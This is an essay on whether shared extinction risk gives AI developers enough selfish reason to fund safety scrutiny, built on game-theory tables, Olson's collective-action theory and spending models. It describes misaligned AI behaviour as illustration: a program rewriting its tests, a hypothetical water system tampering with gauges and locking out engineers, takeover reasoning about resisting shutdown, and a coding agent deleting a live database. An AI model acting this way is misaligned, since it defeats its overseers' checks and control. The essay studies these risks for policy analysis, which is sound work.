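# Self-interest and the collective interest in AI safety investment

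## The argument that everyone has the same reason to examine AI goals

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing unintended harm. Part of the work is examining which goals a system has picked up in training and whether anyone would want it to have them. This research takes money and time, and the company building the system usually decides how much of it to do, though sometimes a government does.

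If a powerful AI system with the wrong goals killed everyone or took control of the world from humans, its builders would suffer the same fate as everyone else. They therefore seem to have a selfish reason to prevent at least the worst outcomes that people fear from advanced AI. This differs from a standard worry in economics, where the person who causes a harm does not suffer from it. For example, a factory owner who lives upstream saves money by dumping waste into a river and has no selfish reason to stop, even though people downstream get sick.

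Why, then, would anyone need persuading to check the goals of such a system? In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, a philosophy teacher reports that many students, on first understanding the case for existential risk from AI, ask why people are still building it. The question is more pressing because some of the builders say they share this fear. The 2025 essay *What if we just didn't build AGI* collects their statements (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across nearly all mental work). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the bad case in January 2023 as "lights out for all of us". That October, Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe between 10 and 25 percent.

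*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* narrows the question to chief executives. A worker who fears the technology gains little by quitting, because the company will hire someone else. But a chief executive decides how the company spends its money. If he values his own survival and thinks the danger is near, it is odd that he keeps spending on more capable systems.

These people may not believe what they say, or they may be reckless. But the puzzle can also be explained if they are sincere and prudent, and those explanations depend on a few distinctions.

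### Terms

A *misaligned system* is an AI system that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Suppose a company trains a program to write software and rewards it whenever its code passes a set of tests. The program learns to rewrite the tests so that its code always passes. Its goal is now to pass the tests, which the company wanted only as a sign that the software works.

*Scrutiny of AI goals* means checking which goals a system has and whether it should have them. An engineer who discovers that the program's goal is to get passing grades has done only the first check. The second matters even when a system does what its makers asked. A hospital may get exactly the scheduling system it ordered, one that maximises the number of patients seen per day, and somebody still has to ask whether that is a good goal.

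*Safety deliberation* is the time, money and attention that people spend on such scrutiny before they build or release a system, including the delay it causes. If a company holds back a finished product for six weeks while twenty engineers examine it, the company pays their salaries and loses six weeks of sales. It may also lose customers to a competitor. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) counts the loss of a first-mover advantage among the costs of careful development. It adds that this advantage does not always exist, since a latecomer can borrow from the front-runner's research and enter a market it understands better.

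*Self-interest* is what is good for the person or organization making a choice. A company's self-interest is mostly profit, its chief executive's includes staying alive, and a state's includes security. The *collective interest* is the total good of everyone the choice affects, with the chooser counted once like anybody else. When a landlord repairs a boiler that leaks carbon monoxide into a house with ten tenants, her self-interest includes avoiding a lawsuit, and the collective interest also includes the tenants' lives.

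Real companies have motives other than profit. Askell and colleagues mostly assume they don't, though they say they find this implausible. They defend the assumption as a worst case, because other motives will generally push companies toward more care. The argument from shared risk can be tested the same way, by assuming that people care only about themselves, because its appeal is that it should work even on them.

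An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who chooses it. For example, a car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its driver. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* applies this idea to AI. A person may stake his own life on a wild bet, but if he also stakes other people's lives, he imposes a cost on them even before anyone knows the outcome.

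In a footnote, Askell and colleagues remark that companies will not treat a widespread safety failure as an externality if it hurts them or their customers, though they may still give it too little weight. Strictly speaking, only the company's own loss is internal. Everyone else's loss is still external, and is no smaller because the company also suffers.

A *public good* benefits everyone, whether or not they contributed to it, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Clean air is the usual example. Avoiding a catastrophe is another, because nobody can be excluded from the benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) explains that the community gains more from a contribution than the contributor loses by making it, but people are tempted to free ride because they benefit from what others contribute anyway.

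### Three games

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its central idea is *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can still leave every player badly off.

In a simple example, two companies, A and B, are each about to release a similar system. Each can be careful (cooperate) by spending time on safety deliberation, or it can rush (defect). The numbers below are invented, higher is better, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

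In a *prisoner's dilemma* each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A market that richly rewards the first arrival might look like this:

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A rushes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 5 by rushing and only 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and nothing by being careful. So A rushes whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so the only equilibrium is for both to rush, and they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by both being careful.

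Now add a shared danger. Let a rushed release by either company cause an accident that costs each of them 3, and suppose a second rushed release makes the accident no worse. Subtracting 3 from every cell except the top left gives a *stag hunt*, a game in which cooperating is best if the other cooperates and defecting is best if the other defects:

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
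| **A rushes** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

The name comes from a story, going back to Rousseau, about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either can leave and catch a hare alone. The game has two equilibria, one where both companies are careful and one where both rush. With these numbers, A does better by being careful only if it thinks B is more likely than not to be careful. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would do better by rushing even if it were certain that B would be careful.

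Change one more thing, and let each rushed release do its own damage, so that two of them cost each company 6. The result is a *harmony game*, in which each player does best by cooperating whatever the other does:

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **A rushes** | 2, −3 | −5, −5 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 2 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets −3 by being careful and −5 by rushing. Each company therefore does better by being careful whatever the other does, so neither needs to trust the other.

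Which game the players are in depends on how large the harm is and how much each player's own choice adds to it, not just on whether both get hurt. People who reason that everyone will be careful because everyone shares the risk probably have something like the harmony game in mind. But the risk is just as shared in the stag hunt, where the accident lowers both companies' payoffs by 3. If it lowered each payoff by 1 instead, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

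### The argument in five premises

The *coincidence claim* is the claim that private and collective reasons to scrutinise AI goals coincide because everyone bears the risk. It fits in a sentence, which is part of its appeal. As an argument about what people will actually pay for, it needs rather more:

1. The harm from a misaligned system falls on everyone, its makers included.
2. Whoever bears a risk has a self-interested reason to reduce it.
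3. That reason is large enough to pay for adequate scrutiny.
4. Competition does not cancel it.
5. People see the reason and act on it.

Therefore, self-interest will fund adequate scrutiny of AI goals.

Most of the argument's persuasiveness comes from the first two premises, but they establish only that a self-interested developer has some reason to examine an AI's goals. The developer may have a better reason to do something else. Premise 3 is about how large the reason is, and "large enough" is ambiguous. It could mean large enough to justify some checking, or large enough to justify as much checking as would be best for everyone together. The conclusion requires the second meaning, but everyday prudence supports only the first.

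Premise 4 involves other developers. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each company would choose care if it could choose for both, but each rushes. Premise 5 depends on psychology and how organisations work. Smokers, for example, have an excellent self-interested reason to quit, yet many continue to smoke.

If premise 3, 4 or 5 fails, the conclusion no longer follows. It may still be true that shared danger gives developers some selfish motive for caution and that the world is better off for it. Much of the disagreement about the coincidence claim comes from people defending this weaker claim against critics of the stronger one.

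### Agreement in direction and agreement in amount

*Agreement in direction* holds when self-interest and the collective interest both favour some scrutiny over none. *Agreement in amount* holds when they favour the same level of scrutiny. The games above cannot distinguish the two because players can only choose between care and haste, whereas in real life care comes in degrees.

Consider two people instead. Ada plans to release an AI system on a computer network that she shares with Ben. The release will earn her $35,000 whatever happens next, and Ben gets nothing from it. If the system turns out to have the wrong goals, it will wreck the network and cost each of them $100,000. The chance of that is 40 percent if Ada does no checking. Each week of checking costs her $8,000 and halves the chance. These are the average results of releasing, in thousands of dollars:

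| Weeks of checking | Chance of disaster | Ada's result | Ada and Ben together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | −5 | −45 |
| 1 | 20% | +7 | −13 |
| 2 | 10% | +9 | −1 |
| 3 | 5% | +6 | +1 |
| 4 | 2.5% | +0.5 | −2 |

Ada would check the system without any outside pressure. Releasing it unchecked would lose her $5,000 on average, so she checks it for two weeks and expects to make $9,000. Ben also wants it checked if it is going to be released, though he and Ada may disagree about how much checking to do.

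Ada spends less than would be best for the pair. A third week would cost her $8,000 and save each of them $5,000. The pair would gain $2,000 on average, but Ada would lose $3,000, so she stops at two weeks.

Ada is neither ignorant nor reckless, she has no competitor, and the disaster would hurt her exactly as much as it would hurt Ben. Premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 hold, but premise 3 fails on the reading required for the conclusion to follow.

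The same table illustrates what *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls the dangerous valley problem. A system is in the valley when it is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for society to benefit. If Ada had no way to check her system, she would not release it. One or two weeks of checking make the release worthwhile for her, but Ben loses more than she gains, so together they are worse off than if no checking had been possible.

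Ada and Ben could still agree on how much checking to do. If Ada learned nothing from a third week of checking, they could disagree only about whether to release. If a court could make her pay for Ben's loss as well as her own, she would choose three weeks without being asked.

### Where people stand

Some think that private and collective interests coincide. On this view, a developer who understood the danger would slow down for his own sake, so better evidence about the risk would do more good than new incentives. Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about their expectations, lends this view some support. She argued in TIME in 2023, and again in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, that racing is not clearly wise even for the selfish. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) accepts a commercial version of the argument, that making products safe is generally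 profitable, since people would not pay much for a car without working brakes. But it also warns that rivals may rush to market anyway.

That warning leads to the view that interests coincide only under coordination. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that are both harmed if either hurries. They find a prisoner's dilemma when the reward for hurrying exceeds that harm and a stag hunt when it does not. Askell and colleagues hold a similar view. They believe that many AI companies would prefer risk levels closer to what is best for society, but that competition can stop each of them from getting there alone.

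Still others hold that the interests diverge because a developer keeps much of the gain from a risky release but bears little of the harm, and that rivalry worsens the problem. The University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy describes a model, presented by the political economist Wioletta Dziuda, in which every firm shifts resources from safety to speed as more firms enter the market. Grace, despite her doubts about racing, also sees a divergence. She observes in TIME that most people have little at stake in whether Meta beats Microsoft, while the researchers and investors involved may care a great deal.

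## Which harms from AI goals fall on everyone

The argument's first premise is that a misaligned system harms everyone, including its makers. This would be true of a system that killed all of humanity, but not of a scheduling program that sends one patient to the wrong clinic. Most of the harms people fear from AI goals fall between these extremes, and whether they also affect the makers depends on what goes wrong.

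Suppose a dry country hires a company to build an AI system that will control its entire water supply. The company's engineers live in the capital and drink the same water as everyone else. The system could end up with a goal that nobody wanted and be too powerful for anyone to stop. It could have exactly the goal its owners chose, but other people could hate that goal. Or it could serve its owners well enough while harming people who had no part in the decision, perhaps years later. The engineers are sure to lose their own water only in the first case, where nobody can control the system.

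### Goals that nobody wanted

Suppose the company rewards the system during training whenever the gauges show full reservoirs. The system ends up with the goal of keeping the gauges at "full", and the easiest way to do that is to tamper with them. An engineer who noticed would stop it, so the system locks all the engineers out. It also neglects the reservoirs. The gauges still show plenty of water, but the taps run dry all over the country, including in the engineers' homes.

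In real life somebody would cut the power and open the valves by hand. For the harm to reach everyone, the system would have to be far more capable than this one. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) explains why such a system might turn against humanity without any ill will. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system that plans well has a reason to gather them whatever its own goal is. This idea is called *instrumental convergence*. The system also has a reason to stop people from switching it off or retraining it, because either would keep it from reaching its goal. For these reasons, a system capable of taking control from humanity probably would.

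This reasoning applies no matter who built the system. The makers may even be in more danger than most people, because they are the ones who can turn it off.

If the reasoning is right, a chief executive has about as strong a selfish reason to be careful as he could have. If he rushes such a system into the world and it kills him, he gains nothing from being first, because he can't enjoy his shares. If things go well, the system may create so much wealth that his extra portion hardly improves his life. Either way, the system's safety matters most to him. If he rushes, he misjudges his own interest, and a good explanation could correct that mistake.

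Katja Grace makes a similar point about competition between developers. She wrote in TIME that a party to a classic arms race could, at least in theory, get ahead and win, but that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She had reason to think this was more than a fringe worry, because nearly half of the more than 550 AI researchers she had surveyed in the summer of 2022 gave at least a 10 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction.

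Grace compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that Bob might be about to sprint, and that he would sprint more carefully than Bob, though even that might break the ice. If he sprints and the ice breaks, everyone falls in, including him.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace argues that whether AI developers are racing is a separate question from whether racing is in their interest. This is her reply to the usual objection that developers obviously are racing and say so themselves. She compares them to chess champions who play chess as hard as they can in a room where all the prizes are for checkers, and so are mistaken about what they can win. She also imagines several cities, each hauling a huge wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can do the same. The horses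 may contain treasure or soldiers, so the fact that another city has one is no reason to want a bigger one in your own.

The image of the Trojan horse suits the premise because whatever is inside comes out first in the city that pulled it in. But Grace says only that racing is not *clearly* wise, and leaves open that it sometimes might be. Whether it is depends, among other things, on how much a slower pace improves safety and how bad it would be to come second.

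It also depends on whether a system with unwanted goals would go as far as the argument supposes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss two reasons to doubt that it would. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin has argued that extreme power often serves a goal no better than moderate power, and that fighting humanity for it has downsides. Others think training may produce a bundle of habits, each triggered by a different situation, rather than a system with a single overriding goal.

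Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a vastly superior system would lose very little by taking over, and that useful habits could include grabbing power. They also argue that a system able to do every kind of intellectual work must be able to plan. Even if these arguments failed, they would still worry about a powerful misaligned system. They compare it to a fleet of superintelligent aliens heading for Earth, which would be frightening even if nobody could predict what the aliens wanted. They call the argument from instrumental convergence credible but do not claim to have established it, which they think would take extensive empirical evidence. They allow that some misaligned systems, such as those with narrow and limited goals, may pose much less danger of a takeover. The harm from such a system could easily leave its makers unharmed.

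People also disagree about how many would die if a takeover happened. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* discusses how AI systems might kill people to make it easier to seize or keep power, and how industrial expansion afterwards might kill people as a by-product. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disagrees with parts of that analysis. He expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, partly because he thinks humans would fight back instead of dying passively.

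Whether a harm would fall on everyone matters to a selfish developer. He could not escape extinction, and even a takeover with few deaths would take away his company and his say over the future. But in a disaster that kills many people but spares many others, a rich and well-informed developer might reasonably expect to do better than average.

A disaster can also be enormous without harming everyone. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks over the five years from late 2025. One way an outcome could count as catastrophic was if it killed more than a million people, and a million is about one in 8,000 of those now alive. If a million deaths fell at random, the head of an AI company would have roughly the same chance of dying as an American has of dying on the roads in an ordinary year. That risk doesn't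 stop most people from driving, and it would be a weak selfish reason to delay a valuable product.

So the premise holds only for outcomes in which nearly everyone dies or humans lose control altogether. Even then, the loss is slightly unequal. A man of 80 would lose fewer years than a woman of 30, and he might prefer to be rich for the years he has left. But that would explain the behaviour of very few of the people who run AI companies, since most are much younger and many have children.

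Within that set, though, one company's mistake could kill an engineer at even its most careful rival. One expert whom Saeri and colleagues consulted remarked that every AI developer's recklessness puts the staff of every other developer at risk.

### Goals that some people wanted

If the training works, the company delivers what the water ministry asked for, a system that gets the most valuable harvest out of every litre. The system sends the water to the orchards in the valley, and the villages in the hills have to buy theirs from tankers. Engineers who examine the system find nothing wrong, because it has exactly the goal the ministry intended.

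This system is not misaligned, so the first premise does not cover it. But the coincidence claim is about scrutiny of AI goals in general, which includes whether the ministry chose a good goal. The villagers would want that choice examined, but the orchard owners would not.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the general problem by asking which group's goals a system shares. If the system gives no weight to anyone outside that group, there is no limit to how badly outsiders may fare. Building on an argument by Simon Friederich, they add that a system powerful enough to dominate humanity for its own ends could also do so for someone else's. Anyone who thinks a runaway system could disempower humanity should therefore also worry about who controls an obedient one.

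*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group might use AI to seize power. The head of an institution could give it an AI workforce that is loyal only to him. Someone could make a system secretly loyal to themselves while it appears to serve the public. Or a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves. AI might make seizing power easier than it used to be. According to an argument that Saeri and colleagues cite, economies and states have always needed ordinary people's labour and consent. People who can refuse to work have some hold over those in charge, and they lose much of it once AI can do the work instead.

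However, the insiders could neglect other people's interests without being tyrants. An aligned AI system in effect makes its owner richer, and people who get richer spend most of the extra money on themselves, their families and their friends. Gifts and charity made up only about 3 percent of a typical American household's spending in 2019, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Many people who dislike the suffering of farm animals still eat meat, because giving it up would be a sacrifice and the animals can't object.

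Customers would probably choose AI systems the way they choose human assistants. Someone who hires an assistant wants her to work for him, and he is unlikely to pay the same wage to one who spends her days on whatever would most benefit humanity. If so, companies have little commercial reason to build systems with broadly benevolent goals.

Even insiders with high ideals could be dangerous, because people's ideals differ so much. A society that one government or church considered perfect would be terrible for millions of people outside that institution and for some inside it.

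A good reply to all this is that abundance makes generosity easy. Much of the harm that powerful people do comes from scarcity and fear. A ruler has rivals who want his position, and a company has to make a profit to survive. A person in command of a system that could produce almost anything would have neither problem. He could feed, house and cure everyone on Earth with a tiny fraction of his resources, so he would need only a little goodwill. On this view, the people now leading AI development are probably not sadists or fanatics, and most of us would be happy in a world they had designed.

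The reply is persuasive about food and medicine. If the ministry's system could desalinate seawater for almost nothing, it would be strange for the ministry to keep the hill villages thirsty. But the ministry could also easily forget them. Today a government that ignores part of its population loses their taxes and perhaps an election, and sometimes faces a revolt. A ruler who needs nothing from people, and has nothing to fear from them, can neglect them without deciding to.

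Some wants don't shrink as wealth grows. Two people cannot both own the largest yacht in the world, and someone who wants everyone to follow his religion will still want that after everyone is rich. People also can't be generous with wealth until they have it. Before then, a government that believes its rival is about to gain permanent control over it might well start a war.

Abundance would therefore settle the conflict over who gets water, but not over who decides whether to flood the valley for a new dam. Most people would still prefer a stranger's ideal world to extinction. That preference gives everyone a reason to avoid extinction, but it doesn't give the stranger a reason to ask what others think of that world.

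Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that some of the work on keeping AI systems under control probably makes this problem worse. Someone with a long and complicated plan for using AI against others needs a system that reliably follows his instructions instead of pursuing its own goals. Techniques that make AI systems more predictable and obedient therefore make his plan easier to carry out.

One such technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer, whatever those preferences are. Another is representation engineering, in which researchers find the pattern inside a network that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken it. Designers who had built a system to serve everyone could later use the same tools to make it serve their own purposes. Safety researchers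 also try to build systems that accept correction from humans, so that people can fix a bad goal, but such a system might also accept correction from someone who seized control of it illegitimately.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung deny that better alignment always means more misuse. In theory, a system that served everyone whose interests count morally would have no outsiders to harm. A system might also be aligned enough not to seize power, yet not obedient enough for someone to use it to carry out a coup. But a system could instead be obedient enough for one catastrophic act of misuse and still be nearly as likely as before to escape control. They base their judgement on a handful of techniques that developers use on today's language models, and they admit that it is speculative. They are more hopeful about social measures such as slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk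 assessments and clarifying who is liable for harm, which they think would probably reduce the risks of both misuse and loss of control.

Even a would-be dictator has a strong selfish reason to check whether his AI has the goals he gave it, because a misaligned system could take power for itself. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argued that anyone who attempted a coup with AI would have to trust the AI to seize power, and could not easily use humans to keep it in check. The dictator's self-interest gives him no similar reason to ask whether he should be in charge.

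### Harms that land elsewhere or later

Suppose the ministry changes its mind and tells the system to supply every household equally. The system obeys, and to meet the extra demand it pumps water from a deep aquifer that stretches under the border. Twelve years later the wells in the neighbouring country fail, which nobody intended. The ministry and the villagers are both satisfied, and the company collected its fee long ago.

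The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this sort of situation as a market failure. Private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when the harm is diffuse, delayed, or hard to trace to its source. The harm to the wells is all three. Each farmer across the border loses a little, the loss comes years after the sale, and other people have been pumping from the same aquifer. The farmers would also have to complain to a foreign government, because the system was built and run in another country.

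One example is an AI system that lets people create fake intimate images of someone without her consent. She suffers psychological and social harm that isn't counted in the cost of developing the product. She could in principle sue, but as Bengio and colleagues explain, it is unclear whether existing law can deal with such cases. One company may develop the model, another build the application and a third run it, while a fourth party misuses it. Outsiders rarely have enough information to tell which design choice was to blame.

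Sometimes an AI's developers might not notice the harm. Bengio and colleagues report a study that trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks. A company that relied on those benchmarks would think it had made its product friendlier without creating a new problem. It could keep believing this for a long time, because the bad advice would harm the people who followed it rather than the company.

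Truly misaligned systems can do this kind of damage too. An expert in the study by Saeri and colleagues mentions an anecdote about a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software by itself, which deleted part of a company's live database during a task. It was pursuing a step in its own plan that conflicted with what its user wanted. The expert puts the cost at perhaps a few thousand dollars for a small company. The agent's developer may never have heard about it.

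Another of the experts thinks this will be the more common pattern over the next five years. This expert expects a growing number of narrow systems rather than a single superintelligence. The systems would each pursue a limited goal, such as profit or user engagement, and cause many smaller harms. If so, the first premise will be false of most near-term failures of AI goals, even if it is true of the one people fear most.

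The experts' ratings are consistent with this. Saeri and colleagues asked them to rate how vulnerable different groups are to each risk, from 1 to 5. For nearly all of the risks, the median rating for AI users and for members of the public was 4 or 5. AI developers typically got a 3 or a 4, which Saeri and colleagues attributed more to lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulation than to direct harm. The companies that supply computing power mostly got a 2.

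These figures cover harms ranging from fraud to unemployment, so they are only indirect evidence about AI goals. The experts also agreed much less about groups in the middle of the scale, where developers often fall, than about those at the top. On the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, one expert rated the suppliers of computing power "extremely vulnerable". A system trying to become more capable could use their machines to do so.

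### Who wants which questions asked

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish the technical question of how to give an AI system certain goals from the ethical question of which goals it should have. Scrutiny of AI goals likewise consists of two checks, one technical and one ethical.

If the water system might escape everyone's control, the ministry, the company, the orchard owners, the villagers and the farmers across the border all want to know whether it has the goals its makers intended. None of them gets water from a system that has locked out the engineers and pursues only certain gauge readings. Even hostile governments would want each other to check their AI systems' goals properly, though they might hesitate to share their methods, since a method that prevents a takeover may also help a rival build a weapon that is easier to control.

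The common interest is weaker when the system is less dangerous. Suppose the ministry still orders the system to favour the orchards, but the system follows the order sloppily and some water reaches the hills by accident. The villagers are better off if nobody notices the error, because once the engineers make the system do exactly what the ministry intended, the villagers will have to buy water from tankers again.

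The question of whether the ministry's goal is good is partly a conflict of interests. The orchard owners could lose their water if it is answered honestly, and they could lose a harvest from the delay alone. They already understand the situation, so explaining it again would not help. It is reasonable to hope that people will examine the goals of AI systems that could kill everyone as soon as they understand the danger, but the villagers have little reason to expect the same in their case.

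The conflict is only partial because people often misjudge what is good for them. If the ministry learned that "the most valuable harvest" meant growing almonds for export and importing the capital's bread, it would be glad that somebody had asked what it wanted. People even pay for help resisting their impulses, as when they hire a trainer to make them exercise. A government that doesn't know whether it or its rival will control the most powerful systems also has a selfish reason to want limits on what anyone may do with them.

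All of these give the owner of a system some private reason to think about its goals. But someone who cares only about himself will stop once he is satisfied that the goals are good for *him*. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect commercial developers to behave in much this way. Users will pay more for a system that does what they want, so companies have an incentive to align it with its users, even if that weakens the safeguards against misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think companies should at least publish enough about their training methods for outsiders to see whose interests come first.

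## Why bearing a risk is not enough reason to pay for reducing it

Suppose a misaligned system would kill its makers, their rivals and everyone else, and all of them know it. According to the argument's second premise, each of them then has a self-interested reason to reduce the risk. This is obviously true in one sense, since hardly anyone wants to die, but a person can want a risk to be lower and still have no good selfish reason to pay for lowering it.

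Giving $100 to a safety laboratory barely changes how dangerous the world is, so a potential donor faces almost the same risk whether he gives or not. He also benefits from whatever safety other people pay for, even if he gives nothing.

### Olson's argument

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that self-interest does not necessarily lead workers who all want higher wages, or farmers who all want favourable laws, to act together for them. He found the opposite assumption throughout the social sciences. The members of such a group share an interest in the result but have "no common interest in paying the cost", and each would prefer the others to pay all of it. This remains true even if everyone agrees on what the group should do and how.

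One of his examples is the large corporation. Its shareholders have the legal power to dismiss managers who run the company for their own benefit. But a shareholder with a ten-thousandth of the stock would bear the trouble of a campaign to remove them and get only a ten-thousandth of the gain, so the managers usually stay.

Large groups do sometimes act in their common interest. Olson argues that they do so through coercion or "selective incentives", his term for rewards and penalties that depend on whether a member contributed. Governments, for example, fund their armies through compulsory taxes rather than donations.

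Small groups are different. Olson calls a group *privileged* if at least one member would gain even by paying the entire cost alone. For example, if a group of property owners wants a lower property tax, a member with vast estates could save so much that he would come out ahead even after paying for the whole lobbying campaign. An *intermediate* group has no such member, but it is small enough for members to notice when one of them stops paying. It may get what it wants, but only if its members reach some kind of agreement. In a *latent* group, which is larger still, nobody notices what any one member does, and selfish members contribute nothing unless something besides the common goal leads them to.

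A member of a group will pay for a project alone if its own gain is larger than the whole cost. If a research project costs $20 billion and ten countries would each gain $7 billion from it, together they would gain $70 billion, three and a half times the cost. But no country will fund the project by itself, because it would spend $20 billion to gain $7 billion. If one of them stood to gain $34 billion, it would fund the project alone.

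Even a privileged group usually buys too little of the shared good. The estate owner stops spending when another dollar would save him less than a dollar, though it might save his neighbours much more. The cottage owners pay nothing, because they already have a bigger tax cut than they would have bought for themselves. The estate owner can't easily threaten to stop, because he would lose more than anyone. Olson called this a tendency for the great to be "exploited" by the small, and thought it could help explain why large countries carry so much of the cost of alliances such as NATO.

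A privileged group can also fail if every member waits for another to pay. Olson thought it unlikely that they would all make this mistake permanently, but when the risk is extinction, even a temporary delay could last long enough for the catastrophe to happen.

### What a person, a country and the world would pay

Whether anyone is big enough to pay for AI safety alone depends on how much the spending lowers the risk and how much each person stands to lose. Let X be total spending on preventing a catastrophe, and P(X) the chance that it happens anyway. More spending lowers this chance, but each dollar lowers it a little less than the one before. If the catastrophe happens, each of N people loses something they value at v dollars.

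A person who is the only one paying wants to keep the sum of his spending and his expected loss, X + P(X)v, as small as possible. Write P′(X) for the rate at which the chance changes as spending rises. It is negative, so an extra dollar saves him −P′(X)v on average. He goes on paying while that is more than a dollar and stops when

−P′(X)v = 1.

The same extra dollar helps everyone else too. The group should therefore go on until

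−N P′(X)v = 1.

When one person stops spending, another dollar would still do N dollars' worth of good. This is why Ada, in a case where N was 2, stopped checking her system too soon.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, derives the same two conditions for programmers and administrators who keep a computer system running. He points out that as more identical people depend on the system, the ideal amount of effort rises, but the total effort they choose selfishly stays the same.

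To get actual figures, let the chance of catastrophe be

P(X) = p₀ exp(−X/k),

where p₀ is the chance if nobody spends anything and k sets how far money goes. Every k dollars cuts the remaining risk by about 63 percent. Solving for the point where a payer who counts N people should stop gives

X = k ln(N p₀ v/k),

or nothing at all if N p₀ v/k is less than 1.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe without any spending is 10 percent, k is $10 billion and the loss per person is $10 million. The $10 million is a *value of a statistical life*. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister and economist Andrew Leigh, explains that economists usually work out such figures from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If people would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, the value is $10 million. The economist Charles Jones uses the same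 method to estimate how much society should spend on AI risk.

| Whose losses the payer counts | Spending | Per person | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $0 | $0 | 1 in 10 |
| A city of 1 million | $46 billion | $46,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| A country of 340 million | $104 billion | $307 | 1 in 340,000 |
| All 8 billion people | $136 billion | $17 | 1 in 8 million |

The single person's first dollar lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100 billion. That reduction is worth a hundredth of a cent to him and $800,000 to the whole world. He would have to value his own survival at more than $100 billion before it made selfish sense to give even that dollar.

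A country about the size of the United States would do far better, spending 77 percent of what would be best for the world even if it cared nothing for foreigners. At that level of spending, the expected number of deaths worldwide is about 23,500, including 1,000 of its own citizens. Another $32 billion would reduce the worldwide figure to 1,000. That reduction would be worth about $225 billion to the world but less than $10 billion to the country, so the country would not spend the money.

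Smaller countries would spend nothing once the large one had paid. A country of 70 million would spend about $89 billion if it were alone, but the large country's spending already gives it more safety than that money would buy. The Australian Treasury lecture makes the same point about safeguards on AI and biology, which each government has reason to hope others will pay for.

### What the figures assume

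The most important assumption is that the country is a single payer. Its 340 million citizens, acting separately and selfishly, would pay nothing, just like the person in the first row. The country would spend the $104 billion only if a government taxed them and spent the money on their behalf, which is one of Olson's solutions to the problem. Taxation lets citizens act on a shared interest, but it doesn't give each of them a private reason to donate.

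We also can't safely assume that the government will use its power this way. Olson himself remarked that states often have ambitions separate from those of their citizens. A president who cared only about his own life would belong in the first row too, except that he can spend other people's money. A new government can also reverse earlier policies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a 2023 US executive order that required companies building powerful AI models to share safety details with the government. President Trump cancelled it after taking office.

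The other, less political assumptions are that money reliably buys safety, that every dollar works equally well whoever spends it, that nobody profits from taking the risk, and that everyone's life has the same dollar value. Governments of poor countries use much lower figures than $10 million, but a government with four times as many citizens as another, each valued at a quarter as much, would spend the same amount. The $10 million figure is also meant for small risks, and it becomes unreliable when the stakes are large compared with what people own. A resident of the city may find it worth $46,000 to cut his risk of death from 10 percent to almost nothing, but many residents don't have that much.

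The table also leaves out people who don't exist yet. Counting a hundred times as many lives would raise the world's ideal spending by $46 billion but wouldn't raise any selfish payer's spending.

One objection is that the comparison with ordinary public goods is misleading. *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*, a short online post, argues much as Olson would that people aren't automatically motivated to protect everyone from extinction. A commenter replies that someone who does far more than his share to prevent extinction, and succeeds, has saved his own life. By contrast, someone who limits his catch while everybody else overfishes usually ends up worse off, even if the fish survive.

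The commenter is right about anyone whose effort decides the outcome. A billionaire who could stop the catastrophe for $1 million, and knew that nobody else would, should pay at once. In Olson's terms, he would make humanity a privileged group. But the commenter assumes that the effort will succeed, which an ordinary donor can't assume. His $100 almost certainly changes nothing, so he has to multiply the value of his life by the tiny probability that his donation saves it.

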